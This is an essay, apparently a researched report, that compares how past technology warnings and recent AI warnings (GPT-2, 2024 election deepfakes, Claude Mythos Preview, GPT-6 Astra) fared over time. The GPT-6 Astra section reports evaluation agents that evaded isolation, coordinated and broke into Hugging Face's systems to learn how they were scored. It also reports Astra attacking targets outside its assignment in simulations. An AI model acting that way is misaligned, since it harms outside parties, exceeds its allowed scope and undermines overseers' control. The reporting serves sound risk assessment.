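A simple calculation shows why the national figures moved so late. Suppose a motor raises a factory's productivity by 5% in the old layout and by 30% in a new one. If 5% of factories have motors in the old layout, average productivity is higher by

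0.05 × 5% = 0.25%.

If half of them have the new layout, it is higher by

0.5 × 30% = 15%.

The number of electric factories rose tenfold, but the total productivity gain rose sixtyfold. An economist measuring productivity in 1900 could not have distinguished the first gain from ordinary fluctuations.

The engineers were right about the direction of the change, but they could not have predicted its timing from their knowledge of how a motor worked. The timing depended on the price of electricity, the age of existing factories and what managers learned from one another.

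Economists dispute how much of the surge was due to electricity. David found that growth in motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. But in the same years, wages rose after the United States restricted immigration, and assembly lines spread. Higher wages gave owners a reason to buy labour-saving machines with or without electricity, whereas assembly lines benefited from motors. An economist who asks what would have happened without electricity therefore has to decide whether assembly lines would still have spread.

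Some sceptics also dispute what the case implies for later technologies, arguing that the spread of electricity has little in common with the spread of computers. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the comparison. It argues that several rival explanations for weak productivity growth can all be true, because a change of this size takes time to apply and also distorts the statistics, as in the productivity J-curve.

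### Railways

In 1812 the American engineer John Stevens published a pamphlet urging New York to build a steam railway instead of the Erie Canal. He saw nothing to prevent a steam carriage from reaching 100 miles an hour. He had calculations of friction and cost but no railway to show, and the state built the canal. The locomotive *Rocket* settled much of the technical question in 1829, when it reached nearly 30 miles an hour in a public contest at Rainhill in England.

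By 1890 the United States had more than 150,000 miles of railway, and many historians came to think that the country could not have grown as it did without them. Robert Fogel challenged this in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He asked how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods by water and wagon:

social saving = quantity shipped × (cost by water and wagon − cost by rail)

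If railways carried 10 million tons of grain at $3 a ton, and shipping it by boat and wagon would have cost $5 a ton, the social saving would be $20 million. Fogel regarded the social saving as an upper limit on the true loss from not having railways, because at the higher price people would have shipped less grain or grown it closer to their customers.

Robert Fogel estimated that American railways saved about 2.7% of national output on transporting farm products, and under 5% on all freight. He also drew up plans for canals that Americans could have dug if they had had no railways. With those canals and better country roads, he estimated that the saving on farm products would have been about 1.8%. On these figures, railways were useful but not indispensable. Paul David and others disagreed. One objection is that cheap transport lets firms grow and lower their costs, and freight bills do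 not include that gain.

*Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) returned to the question with a different measure. Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped the railways and waterways, calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and used these routes to work out each county's "market access", which is higher when the county can trade cheaply with many large markets. Market access can change even for a county with no new track, because a railway elsewhere can open a route for that county or strengthen its competitors.

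They found that farmland rose in value by about 1.1% for each 1% rise in market access. If a county lost 60% of its access, its land would keep a fraction

0.4^1.1 ≈ 0.365

of its value, a loss of nearly 64%. In the 2013 version of the study, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have reduced the total value of American farmland by 64%. New canals would have avoided only 13% of this loss, and better roads 20%, so the loss would still have been about 56% or 51%. The published article lowered the 64% to about 60%.

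A loss of 64% sounds far larger than Fogel's 2.7%, but the figures measure different things. Land value is a stock of wealth, and output is a yearly flow. American farmland was then worth about two-thirds of a year's output. At an interest rate of about 8%, the lost land value corresponds to a yearly loss of

0.64 × 0.67 × 8% ≈ 3.4% of output.

That is only a little above Fogel's estimate for agriculture. The estimates for canals and roads are also close. Canals and roads together removed about a third of Fogel's loss, and Donaldson and Hornbeck's 13% and 20% also total about a third, if the two effects can be added.

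Manufacturing may change the answer more, since *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* finds that railways had substantial effects on it. Many counties were using too few workers and materials, so one more dollar spent on them would have produced goods worth more than a dollar. When railways brought more activity to these counties, revenue rose by more than costs. Fogel's method leaves out this gain because it assumes businesses were already using resources efficiently. If they weren't, the social saving is no longer an upper limit on the railways' benefit.

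All these estimates remove railways from the economy of 1890, rather than describe a country that never had them. In that country, people might have settled in different places, and engineers might have developed motor vehicles sooner, as Fogel suggested. The longer the imagined country goes without railways, the less we can infer about it from historical records.

### The year 2000 bug

Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Anyone who understood the programs could see that some would miscalculate ages, debts or delivery dates. Unusually, everyone also knew exactly when the trouble was due, but they did not know how many important systems had the fault or how failures would spread between companies.

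The evidence about the Year 2000 problem was poor. In early 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* of false rumours about massive test failures and of companies that played down real problems. That September, the committee warned that breakdowns abroad could cause shortages and perhaps a mild downturn in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. It was especially worried about China, Russia, Italy and several oil producers.

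American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion repairing computer systems for the year 2000. When the year began, there were hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, trouble with a spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange.

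Countries that had done much less to prepare for Y2K also had few problems. According to Nextgov (1999), Russia's defence ministry had skipped the line-by-line check of its software for lack of time. Many small American firms had planned to wait and repair whatever broke, and they had no wave of failures either. Maggie Parent, who represented Morgan Stanley in an international group working on the problem, had expected "significant blowouts", according to the Cult Education Institute's *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*.

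Countries that did little about the year 2000 fault fared as well as the United States, but this doesn't show that the American repairs were unnecessary, because those countries differed in other ways. Many relied less on computers. Those that started late could use American tools and experience, and some made large repairs in the last two months of 1999. Others set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the fault. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign plants, and utilities switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty.

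Some failures also stayed out of the official record. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international centre collecting them, though reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chair, said some people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

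The comparison is inconclusive, as an invented example shows. Country A has 100,000 computer systems, spends heavily and has 200 failures, while Country B has 10,000 systems, spends little and has 20 failures.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was right | 20% of systems faulty, 99% of faults repaired: 200 failures | 2% faulty, 90% repaired late or handled by staff: 20 failures |
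| The warning was exaggerated | 0.2% faulty, repairs unnecessary: 200 failures | 0.2% faulty, repairs unnecessary: 20 failures |

Both explanations predict the same results. Counting the faults that programmers found before they repaired anything would distinguish between them, because in country A the count would be 20,000 under one explanation and 200 under the other.

The warning about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and lifts, was largely a false alarm. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 indicated a rate of 0.001%. For a plant with 10,000 chips, this lowered the expected number of failures from 200 or more to about 0.1.

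For ordinary software the answer is less clear. The faults that escaped repair show that the mechanism was real, but not how much damage the repairs prevented. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, and according to USINFO (2000), the director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center said the work had averted a crisis. Both the committee and the center had promoted the effort they were judging. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* reported in 2009 that no other government, private or academic body had since investigated whether the money was well spent.

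### Where the forecasts succeeded and failed

| Case | Technical claim | Wider claim |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | One bomb can destroy a city centre: correct | It will decide the war: disputed |
| Bombing of cities | 50 casualties per ton: much too high | Civilians will force a surrender: wrong for Britain and Germany |
| Electric motor | Motors can replace shafts and belts: correct | Factories will be transformed: correct, but decades later |
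| Railway | Steam can haul loads fast over land: correct | The economy depends on it: disputed |
| Year 2000 bug | Programs will misread the date: correct | Vital services will fail: did not happen, perhaps because of repairs |

The technical claims were most reliable where people understood the mechanism and could check its parts. Frisch and Peierls could not test a small bomb, but they could use measurements of how uranium behaved. Their case also shows that a forecast can contain a huge error and still be useful if its conclusion does not depend on the exact number, since a bomb was worth building whether it needed 1 kg of uranium or 50 kg.

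The wider claims depended on how people would respond, which nobody could test in advance. British planners could not know how Londoners would behave after a month of air raids. A factory owner in 1900 could measure the power lost in a shaft, but not how long competitors would take to rebuild their factories. Some responses were reactions to the forecast itself, such as the evacuation of British cities and the repair of old software.

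Several results do not fit this division. Engineers understood how a chip could misread a date, but their estimates of how many chips would do so were wrong by a factor of thousands. Estimating how often something fails requires a sample, even when the cause of failure is understood. The casualty ratio also lacked an adequate sample, since it came from a handful of raids.

People sometimes also predicted correctly how others would respond to a technology. The engineers of 1900 foresaw the general effect of motors on factories, even though it depended on the decisions of thousands of owners. They probably succeeded because each owner stood to gain from the change, whatever the others did. Observers had no similar common interest from which to predict what the Japanese cabinet would do in August 1945.

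Frisch and Peierls said they were not competent to discuss strategy, but they argued that no shelter could protect people from an atomic bomb on a large scale, so the best reply to a German one would be the threat to use another. Germany never came close to building one, but Reed thinks this argument anticipated the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on that threat. Neither has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People still dispute whether the threat is the reason, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

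## How have earlier warnings about AI models turned out?

Warnings about AI models are much more recent than railways or atomic bombs, so fewer of their outcomes are known. But the people who gave them usually published the claim on a known date with some of the evidence, so each claim can be compared with what people knew roughly one month later and, in most cases, after six months or more.

### GPT-2

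On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. It withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and released only a version about 8% as large. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing.

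The evidence at the time consisted mostly of writing samples. OpenAI's staff usually needed a few tries to get a good one, and even on familiar topics the model succeeded only about half the time. The model sometimes described fires burning under water. Nobody had measured how much it would help a spammer, and OpenAI limited its claims accordingly. It said it could "imagine" these misuses, called its decision an experiment, and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It did not say when misuse would appear or how much would bear out its warning, but it promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

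In May 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 about a quarter of the full size, partly because many other groups could already train something similar. It followed up in August, as promised. According to the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions released by then and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Its research partners had confirmed that GPT-2's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and very difficult to detect. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

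The difficulty of detecting GPT-2's text weakens the finding that nobody had misused it. Suppose spammers had run 50 campaigns with the model, and investigators had a 2% chance of recognising each one. The chance that they would have found none is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

Restricted access probably did not prevent much harm either. OpenAI held the full model back for only nine months, and five groups had their own copies within six months, although some of them also chose a staged release. The delay did give researchers time to study the model's output before anyone could download the full version.

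Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back at it in 2024, when anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20 (Willison, 2024). He compared forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone can have the right idea and still get the timing wrong. That lesson is reasonable, but it can also be used to defend any warning without a date. If OpenAI had predicted a specific amount of AI-written spam by 2021, people could have checked whether the warning was early or wrong.

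### The 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces", and claimed that AI was amplifying it. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, described AI-made fakes of politicians as "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to Tech Policy Press. In August, the computer scientist Hany Farid wrote that AI-made misinformation would "definitely impact" the American election, though nobody knew by how much. His forecast appears in Farid and McIsaac (2024), in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*

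These three warnings were tied to elections, so they had a date, but none included an estimate of how many votes would change. Farid's forecast could hardly be wrong, since even one changed vote would count as an impact.

Others expected much smaller effects. Kapoor and Narayanan had already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, cautioned against fears that AI would directly affect election results. They still urged regulators to act before the British election in July, to protect trust in the vote (Think Digital Partners, 2024).

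The Turing Institute identified only 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British election campaign, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases that *WIRED* had collected from elections around the world and found that half weren't deceptive. They also estimated what similar content would have cost without AI in each case, and found that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make anyway. This is a stronger argument than a count alone, because it compares what happened with what people could have done without AI.

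The best-known case came in January 2024, when up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the scheme. PolitiFact also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who said that AI did not drive two of the main false stories in the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about hurricane relief.

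### Few cases found, or no effect?

The Alan Turing Institute told the British parliament that it had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI meaningfully affected the results of the 2024 elections. This does not show that AI had no effect, but the institute gave two reasons to think the effect was small. AI content made up a small part of the misleading material in circulation, and many of the people who saw it already agreed with its message.

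An invented election with 30 million voters shows what such findings can exclude. Suppose a fake video reaches 500,000 voters and persuades 1% of them to switch from one party to its rival. That is 5,000 people. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap between the parties changes by 10,000 votes, or

10,000 / 30,000,000 ≈ 0.03 percentage points.

This could decide a very close race, but no poll could detect it. A complete count of the votes would not show it either, because nobody knows what the count would have been without the video.

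A large effect is much easier to rule out. To change the gap by five points, fakes would have to make 750,000 people switch their votes. At the same 1% rate, they would need to reach 75 million people, more than twice the electorate. A small number of viral cases is therefore good evidence against a large swing, provided that fakes persuade few of the people who see them, but it is almost no evidence for or against a small one.

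Brookings criticised both sides for going beyond the data. It called the warnings premature, but thought it equally rash to conclude that AI had not mattered in the 2024 election. Some researchers are also concerned about effects that would not change an election result. The Turing Institute's final report, published a week after the American vote, found that deceptive AI content had amplified conspiracy theories, and raised fears that AI threats and the hype around them were "eroding trust", according to UKTN (2024). A researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. Someone who agrees could accept the counts of viral cases and still think the warnings were partly right.

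Restricted access can't explain the small effect, since a street magician could get the tools he needed for a dollar. The early conclusion about 2024 still holds, but it applies to the tools of that year. Stockwell (2025) returned to the subject for the Turing Institute in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* because the tools had developed rapidly since then.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

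The first claim was about what models could do at the time, and the evidence for it was unusually good. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked its models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws Mythos had found, because over 99% were still unrepaired. For some, it instead published a hash, a short code calculated from a document containing the evidence. Nobody can feasibly write a different document with the same hash, so once Anthropic releases the original, outsiders can confirm that it had the evidence in April. The company promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

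The forecast did not specify how to measure "severe" or what date "not long" meant. Carlini and colleagues were somewhat more specific about who would gain. They expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long term, as had happened with earlier automated tools for finding flaws, but thought attackers might gain more in the short term if developers released models carelessly.

#### The British tests

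The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos independently. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control, a job that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, as AISI reported. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about

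(10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 ≈ 18 steps.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was better at this task, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. This is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that network before.

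The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests therefore show that Mythos can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but not how often it would succeed against a company whose staff were watching.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months (growing about 2.8 times a year), and in February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months (about 5.9 times a year). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, though it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

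#### Verdicts in the first months

In May, Reuters reported that the early fears looked overstated, and research on cybercrime forums found little benefit from AI. But in June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued its own warning.

By then, some evidence also supported the warning. On 11 May, Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use the attack widely, but their own mistakes probably interfered. The criminals had probably used a model other than Mythos, since Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations.

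Anthropic reported on 22 May that Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws. The company estimated that 6,202 of them were serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed 1,587, or about 91%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. This was good evidence for the claim about Mythos's ability, but it did not show that anyone had been harmed.

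#### More flaws found

The clearest change since April is that software makers are disclosing more flaws. Epoch AI (2026) found that disclosures of serious flaws by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It also reports that such organisations published about 1,550 in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. Microsoft's July update fixed a record 622 flaws, and the company credited AI for the surge.

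This is a large effect, but not the one people feared. A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, and the organisations with access to Mythos were using it to find and repair flaws. The benefit depends on how quickly repairs follow. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models in open-source software, and knew of repairs for 629 of them, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) explains that many companies also take weeks or months to install a repair once it exists.

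#### Have attacks followed?

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined the first half of 2026 and identified 1,061 flaws that had been found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that AI discovery was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", The Next Web reported.

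Garrity's figures are a good reason to doubt that attackers are rushing to use every flaw AI finds, but weak evidence against Anthropic's warning. If attackers use the same share of a larger number of flaws, there are still more attacks. The warning was also mainly about attackers who use AI themselves, and they can use it to attack flaws that people discovered. VulnCheck's figure of 14 would not include those attacks.

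The sample from Mythos was also tiny. By the middle of the year, the 23,000 findings from Anthropic's project had led to only 126 published entries and one confirmed attack, according to Joos (2026). If attackers used flaws from the project at the ordinary rate, the expected number would be

126 × 1.3% ≈ 1.6.

One attack is therefore an entirely ordinary result, and a rate twice as high could easily have produced it too.

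Google's figures cover two more months and show a clearer rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is the original report, and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the main results. Google recorded 141 flaws that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. The monthly average rose from

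127 / 12 ≈ 10.6 to 141 / 8 ≈ 17.6,

an increase of about two-thirds. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, and attackers used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year. Google and VulnCheck evidently count exploited flaws differently, since VulnCheck logged 495 in six months, so their percentages are not comparable.

Chance would almost never produce a rise of two-thirds over eight months if attacks on different flaws were independent, but they are not quite independent. One hacking campaign can use several flaws, and Google warns that such campaigns affect the monthly counts. Even if the rise is real, Mythos may not have caused it, since three of the eight months came before the announcement. Google's researchers raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to exploit flaws that have already become public.

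Attacks on flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about rose less, from 8 a month to 11. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests that AI may not yet be good enough to find important unknown flaws on a large scale, or that attackers may be finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks secrecy is less likely because so many security researchers are looking for the same flaws. Anthropic's results are hard to reconcile with his first explanation, unless attackers lack models as good as Mythos.

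#### Did restricted access help?

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations. If attackers lack comparable models, this restriction may be part of the reason. It could not have kept such models from them for long on its own, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also well above the old trend by May. Anthropic widened access in stages, and on 6 October it opened its most capable models to security professionals who pass a check.

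Restricting access to a model also doesn't protect people from flaws it has already revealed. Once a software maker announces a repair, attackers can learn about the flaw and target anyone who hasn't installed the repair. This year, defenders' AI agent found a flaw in a remote-access product, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of the announcement. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in October attackers were exploiting a critical flaw that Mythos had found in the file-sharing program Rejetto HFS.

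So far nobody has reported losses large enough to call "severe". As with the year 2000 bug, this could mean the danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked. The harm could also still be to come, since as far as Anthropic knew, most of the flaws it had reported were still unrepaired in November.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Hugging Face incident

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra by formally rating it Critical for cyberattacks, the first of its models at that level. This went beyond saying that it "cannot rule out" such a capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal.

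This rating is a much more precise claim than the one about Mythos, but it concerns only Astra's ability. It does not predict how many attacks will follow or when, so a year without a major attack would not prove it wrong. Anyone challenging it would have to show that Astra fails against well-protected systems even when skilled testers try to bring out its full ability.

There was already some evidence of what AI agents can do outside a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored.

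The Hugging Face incident partly answers the objection to AISI's simulated networks, because the target was a real company with its own security staff and a network that nobody had designed for a model to solve. It shows that a group of AI agents can break into at least one such company. It doesn't establish a success rate, because nobody chose the target at random or counted comparable attempts that failed. It also doesn't show what criminals could do, since few of them could afford to run hundreds of advanced agents at once.

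Restricting customer access would not have prevented this incident, because the agents were working for the developer. Preventing an attack from inside the company requires secure test systems and people who watch what the agents do.

OpenAI began giving Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Later that month, according to The Next Web, AISI reported on a test of an earlier version without OpenAI's cyber filters. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 6.3%. Completing such an attack requires both the ability and some tendency to attack without instructions, so either could explain the difference between the two models. The result is consistent with OpenAI's rating, but a simulation can't show that well-protected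 real systems are vulnerable.

### How long a verdict lasts

The table shows how the evidence for each warning has changed.

| Warning | Evidence at the time | After about a month | After six months or more | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019: people could use it for fake news, impersonation and spam | Writing samples | Little new; OpenAI's first update came in May | No known misuse; five groups had copied the model | Whether the warning was wrong or too early |
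| 2024 elections, from January 2024: AI fakes could change how people vote | Convincing fakes; little evidence of an effect on votes | Few viral cases; no proof that results changed | The same | Small effects, and harm to trust |
| Mythos, April 2026: effects of spreading cyber abilities "could be severe" | Thousands of flaws; 3 of 10 runs on AISI's network | 6 of 10 runs; Reuters reports that fears look overstated | Far more flaws disclosed; more exploited; no clear link to Mythos | Whether attackers have gained much from AI |
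| Astra, September 2026: Critical ability in cyberattacks | OpenAI's own assessment; the July incident | Unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation | Not due until March 2027 | How it would do against well-protected real systems |

The one-month verdict on the elections held up because people had already voted. No later deepfake could change the result, and researchers only had to look for effects that had already occurred. With Mythos, the period in which any harm would appear began with the announcement.

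In VulnCheck's data, half of the flaws that attackers use are first exploited more than 80 days after disclosure, according to Joos. A month was therefore too short, because a verdict after 30 days comes before most of the attacks. The median was 120 days a year earlier, so attackers seem to be getting faster, although part of the change may come from the recent surge in disclosures, which makes the average known flaw newer.

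The monthly counts are also small, so even a large increase could be missed at first. Suppose the average number of exploited flaws had jumped from 10.6 a month to 17.6 on the day of the announcement. At the old rate, chance alone would produce 17 or more in only about 4% of months, so an analyst might treat a count that high as a sign of change. But the first month after the jump would have only a 59% chance of reaching 17. After eight months at the new rate, the analyst would almost certainly notice the change.

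Given the attacks seen by May, it was reasonable to think then that fears of Mythos looked overstated, and nobody has since shown that Mythos caused a wave of attacks. But that view was a poor guide to future disclosures, which were already rising steeply. It was also too early to draw conclusions about attacks, because most attacks on the flaws disclosed that spring had not yet happened.

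## How far can past cases guide a judgement about AI?

The atomic bomb, the railway, the year 2000 bug, GPT-2 and Claude Mythos are famous cases rather than a random sample. They show how a forecast can succeed or fail, but counting them can't show how often each happens. Estimating that requires gathering cases by a stated rule. A few researchers have done this for false alarms, sudden jumps in technology and long-range forecasts.

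### Three collections of cases

For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and asked experts for cases in which a government was said to have regulated a danger that did not exist. They found 88. Hansen and Tickner reviewed these cases again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger was not real.

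| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real danger | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were an American programme to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976, a warning label on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned.

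Hansen and Tickner's figures don't establish their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that governments ignored. They accepted four of 88 alleged false alarms, a count that excludes regulations nobody complained about. Their examples of ignored dangers come from a separate collection, whose editors chose cases where a warning had been ignored. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out alarms that never led to regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led some British parents to refuse the vaccine.

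The second collection, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), covers how suddenly technologies improve. A team that included Kokotajlo measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

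The team examined 38 trends, including the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of them (32%) contained at least one clear jump equal to 100 years or more of progress at the earlier rate. The team chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are.

Most of the trends describe physical features of a technology, and few describe effects on society. The choice of measure strongly affects how often large jumps appear. Of 16 trends in product features, such as the height of buildings, 11 had a jump equal to at least 100 years of progress. There was no jump that large in any of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. Penicillin did not produce a jump of even ten years of progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

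The same collection also gives very different rates for AI depending on the unit. An average trend had 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, which implies a chance of about 1% over ten years. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. If AI developers set four records a year, there will be 40 in ten years, and the chance of at least one jump is

1 − 0.986⁴⁰ ≈ 43%.

The faster a field moves, the bigger a leap must be to equal 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a 100-year jump would be 1,400 points. AI could transform society with a far smaller jump.

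The third collection, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), directly tests 81 forecasts about the year 2020, made between 1991 and 2000 by five authors, one of them a novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, with partial credit allowed. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

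These scores measure readiness rather than effects. A technology counted as ready if some country had built and tested a working system, even if no army had used it in battle. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because a weapon's effects depend on whether a war breaks out. They also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the forecasts, so the study can't show whether the forecasters knew how confident to be. It also leaves out important technologies that nobody forecast.

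Nearly all the forecasts predicted that something would exist, so someone who answered "yes" to every item on the list would have scored about as well as the forecasters. Most of the military technologies they wrote about did arrive, but the result doesn't show that they could tell which ones would.

A stricter rule gives a much lower figure. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. To succeed, a forecast had to get the date right to within 30% of the forecast's length, which is six years either way for a forecast made 20 years ahead. If a weapon predicted for 2020 was ready in 2005, the forecast was right under Kott and Perconti's rule but wrong under the 2013 study's.

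### From a count to a rate

Even a well-chosen collection may give only a rough rate. Suppose an analyst has ten past cases in which people expected a new capability to have decisive effects. Three did, four did not, and historians still dispute the other three. The analyst starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If *s* of *n* cases were decisive, the estimated rate is then

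(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The estimate changes by 25 percentage points depending on how the three cases that historians dispute are counted. It is (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 33%, if they count as "no", and (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 58%, if they count as "yes".

Ten cases would be too few to estimate the true rate of decisive cases precisely, even if nobody disputed any of them. If three are decisive and seven are not, there is a 95% chance under this model that the true rate is between about 11% and 61%. More cases would narrow that range but would not correct mistakes in how the analyst chose or classified them.

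### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The classic evidence comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. In the first experiment, students in Israel read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students then gave the probability of each of four outcomes.

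One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave each group a different outcome as the true one, so at least three of them had false information. In one version of the experiment, students who read only the description gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those who read that the British had won. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among students who read only the description and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

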